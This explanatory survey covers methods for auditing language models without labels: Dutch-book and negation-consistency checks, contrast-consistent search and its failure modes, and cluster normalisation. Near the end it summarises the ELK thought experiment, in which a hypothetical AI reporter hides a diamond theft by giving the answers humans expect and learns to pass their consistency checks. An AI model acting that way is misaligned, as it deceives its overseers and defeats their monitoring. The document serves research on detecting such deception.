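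The way an auditor reads a model's probabilities can also change the direction in which the model appears biased. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether a given label applied and whether it did not. The probabilities of the two statements should add up to one. When they used the probability that the next word from the language model Qwen3.8-27B would be "yes", the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write out a probability, the sum was off by 0.122 on average, and the model leaned towards accepting both.

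Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. It missed by only 0.064, about five times what its own randomness would produce. Since exactly one of the three labels is correct for every text, the average probability for a single label has to be one third. Jev's average was 0.38, so they could show, without knowing any correct labels, that it gives such statements too high a probability.

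A model can also avoid contradictions by committing itself to nothing. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a claim followed from them, and whether its negation did. At most one can follow from consistent premises, so they measured the violation as

v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1),

where p(φ) is the probability of answering that the claim follows and p(¬φ) the same for its negation. Two low probabilities always give a score of zero. Sometimes that is right, because the premises may settle nothing. But Qwen2.5-3B, with an average violation of just 0.025, took a definite position on only 7.4% of the examples. TinyLlama-1.1B took one on 79.4% and violated the rule every time. These models have one to three billion parameters, so the rates don't carry over to large models, but an auditor of any model should report how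 often it commits itself alongside how often it contradicts itself.

### Are consistent models more accurate?

More consistent models may tend to be more accurate, although consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested for this tendency in forecasts of stock returns.

Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Their score is the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who bought the first two bets and sold the third at those prices would gain 0.0334 regardless of the return, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

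They asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, profits varied about a hundredfold while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large gain in consistency went with a slight gain in accuracy. Profits also depended on the prompt, and adding irrelevant details could raise them tenfold.

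In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues compared ten rules using forecasters built on eight language models. They also measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee from them. The table shows how some of these measures correlated with the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

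| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The link between consistency and accuracy depends heavily on the rule. Forecasters that were more consistent about conditional probabilities tended to be more accurate on both sets of questions, but those that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions. With so few forecasters, the individual figures are uncertain. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%, a strategy that satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules perfectly.

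Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten rules together correlated only slightly more strongly. Hu and colleagues' chess scores fit the same pattern. With rotation excluded, the six models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places.

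An auditor usually wants to know which answers to distrust, which a ranking of models doesn't show. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put many different irrelevant sentences before a question, such as one about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitor numbers, and measured how much the answers shifted. On the arithmetic problems, a correct answer was more stable than a wrong one in 91.7% of pairs, averaged over 16 models. On high-school statistics the figure was 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Stability can therefore help an auditor find wrong answers in arithmetic, but it is nearly useless for high-school statistics.

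Making a model's forecasts consistent guarantees a small gain in accuracy when one scores all the related questions together, but it can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its negation, and an auditor lowers both by 0.1. The total squared error falls from 0.74 to 0.72 if the event happens and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself is worse, because it dropped from 0.5 to 0.4.

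The gains have been modest. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the rules they had targeted, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest fully consistent set, which improved its Brier score by 2.8%. When they had a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts, it also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

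For their own method, they trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each related forecast and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from evidence in the reasoning that was missing from the probabilities. The training also rewarded accuracy on events whose outcomes were already known, which an auditor without labels could not do.

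## Contrast-consistent search

Fluri and colleagues checked the negation rule on a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) applies it to the activations, looking for a property that flips between a statement and its negation. If that property is the model's estimate of truth, an auditor without an answer key can flag the questions where it differs from the model's output.

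### From questions to a probe

CCS starts from yes/no questions without answers. Burns and colleagues turn each question into a contrast pair by completing it with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is true. Other tasks can use other endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

The experimenters run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word), normally in the last layer. The two texts differ in truth, but also in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would satisfy the negation rule perfectly, but it would mark "Yes" as the correct answer to every question.

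To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation vector φ(x) the mean of its group, μ⁺ for the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose one activation is 6 for true texts ending in "Yes", 4 for false ones ending in "Yes", −4 for true ones ending in "No" and −6 for false ones ending in "No". If half of each group is true, the group means are 5 and −5. After subtracting each group's mean, every true text has the value 1 and every false text −1, whatever its ending.

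A linear probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations and b is an offset. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

CCS answers a question by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). It picks "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

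| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction for "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss on its own. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has zero consistency loss, and one that outputs 0 for every text has zero confidence loss. Adding the losses rules out both, since the total is 0.25 for the constant 0.5 and 1 for the constant 0. The lowest total for any constant output is 0.20, at 0.4.

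### Which end means true

The last two rows of the table both have a loss of zero but give opposite answers, because replacing p with 1 − p throughout reverses a consistent probe's answers without changing its loss. Training therefore finds a direction without showing which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both labellings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the correct answers and prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%.

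They also describe a way to tell which end of the probe means "false" without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B at opposite ends, one of them must be false, so "A and B" must be false too, and the end where the probe puts it is the false end. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. This only works if the model handles "and" properly and the probe still works on longer sentences, so an auditor would want to take the majority result over many conjunctions.

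An orientation that is right in one setting can also be wrong in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually does better than chance when nothing precedes the question. On questions relevant to a long conversation the model has just read, CCS usually does worse than chance, calling true answers false more often than not.

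### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models released from 2019 to 2021, using ten datasets that covered sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, split evenly between the two answers, and about nine prompts per dataset. They compared the method with "calibrated zero-shot" answers, where the model answers directly and the experimenters shift its threshold until half of its answers fall on each side. A probe trained on the correct labels served as a ceiling. The averages leave out one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

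| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by four percentage points on average, and more than half of that gain came from T5. Its accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. The supervised probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, which shows that the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find.

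A direction learned on one task often worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This is good evidence that CCS doesn't merely pick up a quirk of each dataset, such as which of two labels is more often correct.

In the most interesting test for an auditor, Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts that put a series of absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected a model that imitates its context to go on giving wrong answers even where it had learned the right ones. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

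This result is weaker than it looks. Most of the models hardly reacted to the prefix. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because the model was imitating falsehoods. And CCS kept its accuracy only when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. With activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers.

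A disagreement between probe and output is useful evidence against the output only where the auditor already has some reason to think that the outputs have become unreliable. When two methods disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that CCS and UnifiedQA disagree on 20% of questions. With ordinary prompts, CCS is only 1.7 points more accurate overall, so it would be right in about 54% of the disagreements, barely better than chance. With the misleading prefix, it is 12.9 points more accurate and would be right in about 82% of them.

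### A closer look at what the probe finds

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, repeated the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He also tested probes left at their random starting values, a baseline that Burns and colleagues had not tried. On some easy datasets these untrained probes averaged about 75%, partly because the scoring takes the better of two labellings, so a probe with 30% accuracy is scored at 70%. CCS should therefore be compared with a random probe rather than with 50% accuracy. One of the method's developers responded with the fair point that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth.

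Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Twenty such directions did almost as well as the original. On UnifiedQA, removing the original direction from the activations lowered the accuracy of the next probe only from 92% to 91%. The same developer noted that the twenty probes may sort statements into true and false in much the same way, in which case it matters little which one an auditor uses. That may hold for ordinary questions, but an auditor cares most about cases where a model's belief differs from what a typical person would say. In those cases, the twenty directions could classify statements differently, and the loss would give the auditor no basis for choosing among them.

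He also measured the loss on pairs the probes had not seen in training. It was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from always guessing 0.4. The probes had overfitted, and on new questions they often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. Their answers were still mostly right because the average of the two estimates usually favoured the correct answer.

CCS trains its probe to obey the negation rule, which limits how an auditor can use it to test a model's internal consistency. The probe's consistency on the training pairs is no evidence that the model is consistent. On new pairs, the probe may break the rule because it has overfitted, even if the model is consistent.

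CCS results also depend on which layer is probed. When Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer, but it did better on activations from eight layers earlier. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token, and Roger suspects that its last layer keeps only the information used for that prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, since a supervised probe on the last layer still did well.

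### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same pairs. They took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The sign of a pair's difference along that direction gives the answer. PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and a related clustering method 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. PCA has no explicit rule about truth, yet with the group means subtracted it reached more than 98% of the accuracy of CCS, so most of the success of CCS comes from the pairs and not from the loss.

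PCA does make some use of the negation rule, though. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS called VINC-S, pointed to the standard formula for the variance of a difference. If A and B are the scores of a statement and its negation along some direction, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The variance of the difference between scores A and B is large when the scores are spread out, which resembles confidence, and when A is high where B is low, which resembles consistency. If scores of 1 and −1 are equally common, the variance is 4 when the two scores in each pair are always opposite, 2 when they are unrelated, and 0 when they are always the same. PCA would pick the direction with opposite scores.

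However, PCA would drop that direction for one with larger but unrelated scores. With scores of 2 or −2, the variance is 8 even when a statement's score is unrelated to its negation's. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found cases that look like this in Llama-2-7b. They read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer. On three datasets, PCA then scored between 51% and 56%, while CCS scored 92% to 98%. PCA had found a good direction in each case but ranked it second or fourth. So the CCS loss can help when truth is not the largest difference within the pairs.

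Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two losses, using a slightly modified confidence loss. On five datasets where full CCS reached 87% to 100%, the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100%, while the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. This is surprising because the consistency loss expresses the negation rule, and Burns and colleagues had introduced the confidence loss mainly to exclude the constant answer of 0.5. Even when Schouten and Bloem tried to exclude that answer by other means, the consistency loss alone never averaged more than 77% on any dataset.

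Their explanation is that a probe is easily consistent along any direction in which the activations barely vary. It gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair add up to about one whatever the texts are about. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in well-made pairs truth tends to be one of these. CCS thus depends on truth being salient, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. A later proof that arbitrary features can fit the loss equally well confirms that the loss itself does not define truth.

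Changing the CCS loss has little effect on what the method finds. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues designed a different loss and found that for one setting it produced a probe with almost the same weights as CCS. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's two losses with a single requirement, that the sum of the two vectors in a pair should vary little compared with the vectors themselves. This requirement has an exact solution that needs no random starting point, and it matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

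This version also ranks all the directions by how well they meet the requirement, so an auditor can check without labels whether the pairs isolate a single property. They probably do if one direction stands out, but not if several score about equally. On a dataset about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The higher-ranked one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as smiling at someone, or unpleasant, such as confronting someone. The other predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

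A good part of the human input to CCS is writing the pairs, because so much depends on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even this fairly unsupervised method needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

### Searching for a concept by its relations

Contrast-consistent search uses one relation, negation, to look for one concept, truth. Hänni, writing for a team of six, proposed a more general method. An auditor would list some concepts, write down the relations they must satisfy, and search the model for features that satisfy the same relations. This would be most useful where nobody can supply labels. For example, if a model assigns values to outcomes but nobody knows which values, an auditor can't train a supervised probe for them, but could still look for a feature that satisfies the relations values must satisfy.

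In this framework, each relation becomes a term in a loss:

L = Σₚ λₚ Σₜ rₚ(t)²

Here t runs over examples such as contrast pairs, rₚ(t) is the amount by which the candidate feature misses relation p on example t, and λₚ is that relation's weight. For negation, rₚ is 1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻), which gives the consistency loss of CCS. A label can also be written as a relation that requires the feature to have a certain value on a certain input. An ordinary supervised probe is therefore a search with one relation per labelled example, and an auditor can use any mixture of labels and general rules.

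Logic supplies further relations for truth. If P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true, so at least one of "P", "P implies Q" and "not Q" must be false. Writing t for the feature's value, Hänni turns this into

min(t(P), t(P implies Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0.

Suppose a feature has the value 0.9 for "whales are mammals", 0.95 for "if whales are mammals, they breathe with lungs", and 0.3 for "whales breathe with lungs". The minimum of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 − 0.3 is 0.7, and squaring it gives a loss of 0.49. Raising the feature's last value from 0.3 to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.01. If an auditor wants probabilities instead of truth values, the relations can come from the axioms of probability, which require, for example, that P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

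For preferences, Hänni uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choices between lotteries. The feature takes a pair of lotteries and should be near −1 if the model prefers one and near 1 if it prefers the other. Swapping the lotteries should reverse its sign. Preferences should be transitive, and mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change the preference. Other proposals include detecting search inside a game-playing agent, where the value of a situation should equal the highest value among the options considered, and finding conserved quantities in a model of a physical system, which should stay constant over time but differ between systems.

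Hänni acknowledged that nobody on the team had yet run any of the experiments, apart from CCS and other work that predated the framework, and that many features can satisfy the same relations. A feature that ranks lotteries by expected rainfall passes every test for preferences, because the expected value of any quantity obeys the axioms. In the physics example, any weighted sum of two conserved quantities is also conserved. The search can succeed only if the intended concept is roughly the most natural feature in the model that satisfies the relations.

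Adding relations leaves fewer candidates, but the model may not organise its concepts the way the auditor assumes, and the search would then look for something that isn't there. Wording is also a difficulty, because ordinary sentences often blur the logical differences between "Suppose P; then Q", "P and Q" and "P implies Q", and a model might treat one as another.

### Experiments with more relations

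EleutherAI's VINC-S adds the rule that paraphrases of a statement should get the same score. The group tested it on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. It trained probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether they could separate true from false on Bob's harder ones. The measure was the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over all layers, weighting variance and negation consistency equally gave 0.611. The best settings, which left out negation consistency, gave 0.648. The paraphrase rule helped slightly if at all. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

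Rankings gave better results. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave models sentences such as "The size of China is ___" and trained a probe to assign each country a score. Because there are no labels to show whether China should rank above Canada, training only requires their scores to differ by some margin. The probe ends up with the arrangement of scores that best meets this requirement across all the pairs. On six datasets, these probes did better than prompting on two small models, with 100 and 124 million parameters, and at least as well on one with 7 billion.

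The experiment also shows that enforcing a stricter relation does not always give a better probe. Pairwise comparisons can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so Stoehr and colleagues designed a loss that considers the whole list at once and encourages a different rank for each item. A loss that compared only three items at a time performed better. As with CCS, the method did not determine which end of the ranking was the top, so the researchers counted a perfectly reversed ranking as correct.

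*CCS on compound sentences* reports tests of CCS on single answers and on answers joined by "and" or "or", such as "even numbers are divisible by two and are not divisible by three". The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. On Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, CCS scored about 76% on single answers and 75% on answers joined by "and", but only 60% on answers joined by "or", where untrained probes scored 55%. Supervised probes scored between 96.9% and 97.7% in all three cases, so the activations did separate true "or" sentences from false ones, but CCS did not find the direction that separates them. This may be because "or" sometimes excludes the case where both answers are true, and the probe had no labels to indicate which reading was intended.

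The same post suggests adding losses for compound sentences but reports no test of them. One loss would require the probability of "A and B" to equal p(A) × p(B). That holds when the two claims are independent, or when the model is certain about both, but not in general. If A and B are two wordings of the same claim and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, then "A and B" should also get 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25. Training on this loss would push the probe away from coherent probabilities whenever the claims are related and the model is unsure.

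## Features other than truth that satisfy negation consistency

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is based on the assumption that few properties besides truth flip between a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. They then ran experiments in which CCS found the wrong property.

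### Two theorems about the loss

Let h be any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define a probe that outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No". Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The average that CCS uses as its answer is then h. The probe has a perfect loss, yet it answers "Yes" to "Are kangaroos mammals?", "Yes" to "Are kangaroos fish?" and "No" to "Are cats mammals?". A rule that nothing is both a mammal and a fish would catch the error, but the CCS loss only compares the two completions of one question, so it doesn't check any rule that links different questions.

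The second theorem extends this to probes that output probabilities. Take any probe and any yes/no feature. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the feature, replace p with 1 − p for both texts in the pair. The new probe's answers match the feature on every question, and its loss hasn't changed. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, so that it treats outputs near 1 in the same way as outputs near 0:

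confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

For example, swapping turns the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss and the corrected confidence loss are both 0.01 before and after the swap.

A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe tracks truth. But neither theorem shows that training will find one of these other probes, or even that a linear probe can express one. A linear probe can only use what the activations encode along some direction, and a model is unlikely to encode the presence of a k. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge.

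### Banana, Shed and Alice

The experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's T5 with 11 billion each. Each experiment changed only the prompt and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. The experiments also applied PCA and k-means clustering to the same contrast pairs, and used a supervised probe as an upper bound.

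The first experiment used film reviews, each followed by a sentence calling the review "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a pair. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The supervised probe still worked, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

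A real dataset is unlikely to contain such a feature, so the second experiment used a more natural one. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers, and asked, "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, at every layer the experimenters probed. The effect was weaker on the version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

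A probe like this would mislead an auditor. Suppose the model's answers are unaffected by Alice and are right for 90% of the reviews. The probe would disagree with the model on half of the reviews, and the model would be right in 90% of those disagreements. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model's answers concealed what it had learned, because the probe had detected the wrong property.

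In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt included examples of Alice's answers, which were right except when the topic was a company, and an explanation that she avoided saying "Company" because she was an anti-capitalist. It did not include her opinion on the text being classified. Half of the test texts were about companies. On those, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and so did the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

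The evidence that these probes had found a character's beliefs is weak. In the third experiment, the text that the model reads ends with a sentence such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'", after a warning that she will again avoid "Company". The sentence that reports her wrong answer is then the true one, so the probes that chose it may have been tracking truth. If so, the experimenters were wrong about which sentence should count as true. For the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end. The Banana result has neither problem, so it is the clearest failure of the three, although it is also the least realistic.

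### How a Banana detector can obey the negation rule

A reader objected online that the Banana result looked impossible. A probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Banana" gives the same value to both texts in a pair. That breaks the negation rule, and the loss is 1 for every pair, whereas always guessing 0.4 costs only 0.2. The researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the last word and the label:

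| Label | Last word | "Ends in Banana" | Combined feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combined feature takes opposite values on the two members of every pair, so its loss is zero. Averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) gives 1 for the Banana pairs and 0 for the Shed pairs. The combined feature is therefore the probe from the first theorem, with "ends in Banana" as h.

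The combined feature remains after CCS subtracts the mean of each label's texts. The feature averages 0.5 over both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so the subtraction leaves the differences between individual texts unchanged.

The explanation works only if the model encodes the combination along its own direction. The reader thought this very unlikely, since a model has no obvious use for such a direction, and ran experiments on Llama-2-13B to refute the idea. But linear probes detected such combinations perfectly or almost perfectly in every case tested, including "true" or "false" combined with "banana" or "shed". After the reader shuffled the model's weights, a probe for one of these combinations did no better than it could have using only the simpler features, which suggests that the encoding comes from training. It is still unclear why training produces it.

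Truth takes the same form in this task because it also combines a property of the review, its sentiment, with the label. A sentence calling a review positive or negative is true if that label matches the review's sentiment. The researchers therefore doubted that more normalisation could remove the Banana combination without removing truth as well.

Five of the six people who wrote the paper were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly in implementing AI alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness in newer methods, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which fits the broader doubt.

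### Beliefs that belong to someone else

An auditor could exclude Banana detectors by adding more relations, as Hänni proposed, but Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to be much harder to exclude. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs can satisfy negation consistency, and many other logical rules, just as well as the model's own beliefs do.

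*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives direct evidence that models represent such beliefs, at least for characters in short stories. The researchers gave the model Mistral-7B stories such as one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version, Noor doesn't see the swap and so still believes the false statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained supervised probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many heads carried information about what was true in the story. Most carried none about the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified that belief with over 80% accuracy.

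They also changed the activations to test whether the model used this information. Pushing the activations along the direction for false statements that the character believes raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 95% to 85%. The representation therefore affects the model's answers, although a story that states what Noor saw is a simpler case than the outlook of a political movement.

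An auditor who wants to find the model's own belief would have to distinguish it from all of these features. Burns has suggested that only a few features will behave like truth, so an auditor could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many. They tried to show that CCS can find a group's mistaken beliefs, using statements associated with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of the researchers still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%.

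The auditor's own belief is the most troublesome of these other beliefs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

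Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would give after watching the video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". The two have the same loss if people label every training case correctly, but the human simulator has a lower loss if people make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes.

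CCS doesn't train on human answers, so its training doesn't push it to copy their mistakes. But negation consistency can't distinguish the two reporters, since a person who believes the diamond is there also rejects the claim that it is gone.

Christiano and colleagues also considered checking consistency across situations. Two break-ins might be almost identical except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and a person comparing the two answers might become suspicious. But a reporter could also learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can make. Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive. They think a check might exist that makes honest translation much less work for the reporter than keeping false answers consistent.

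### Normalising within clusters

The Banana problem proved easier to reduce than the researchers feared. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the two activation vectors in each contrast pair and group the pairs whose averages are similar. They then subtract the means of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group, instead of over the whole dataset, and train the probe as usual.

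Subtracting the means removes the combined feature if the groups separate Banana from Shed. In the Banana group, the feature is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" text, so subtracting each mean leaves zero everywhere. Truth remains because the group contains both positive and negative reviews. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on sentiment, averaged over 50 probes. The first experiment used two random words as the distracting words.

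| Method | Random words, usual method | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, usual method | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

In both experiments, clustering closes more than half of the accuracy gap between CCS and the supervised probe. Clustering makes PCA much more accurate when the distraction is random words, but barely improves PCA when the distraction is Alice's opinion.

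Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, though most did no better than chance on sentiment. On three models they couldn't reproduce the anti-capitalist result, and CCS was highly accurate with or without clustering. How often CCS learns a character's view therefore depends a good deal on the model.

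The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption isn't obviously true for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average could easily reflect its sentiment. If the groups separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" text in the group of positive reviews would be true, and subtracting the mean would remove truth just as it removes Banana. An auditor without labels would have trouble noticing this.

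Clustering also doesn't control whose knowledge a probe finds. Laurito and colleagues tested this with claims that invite common misconceptions. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to read each claim literally and avoid common myths. This raised PCA's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79 and CCS's from 0.66 to 0.73, and clustering made almost no difference. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with either prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect on Chinchilla and argued that a method that detects the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction. An auditor has no principled way to choose the prompt, because finding out which one works best requires labels.

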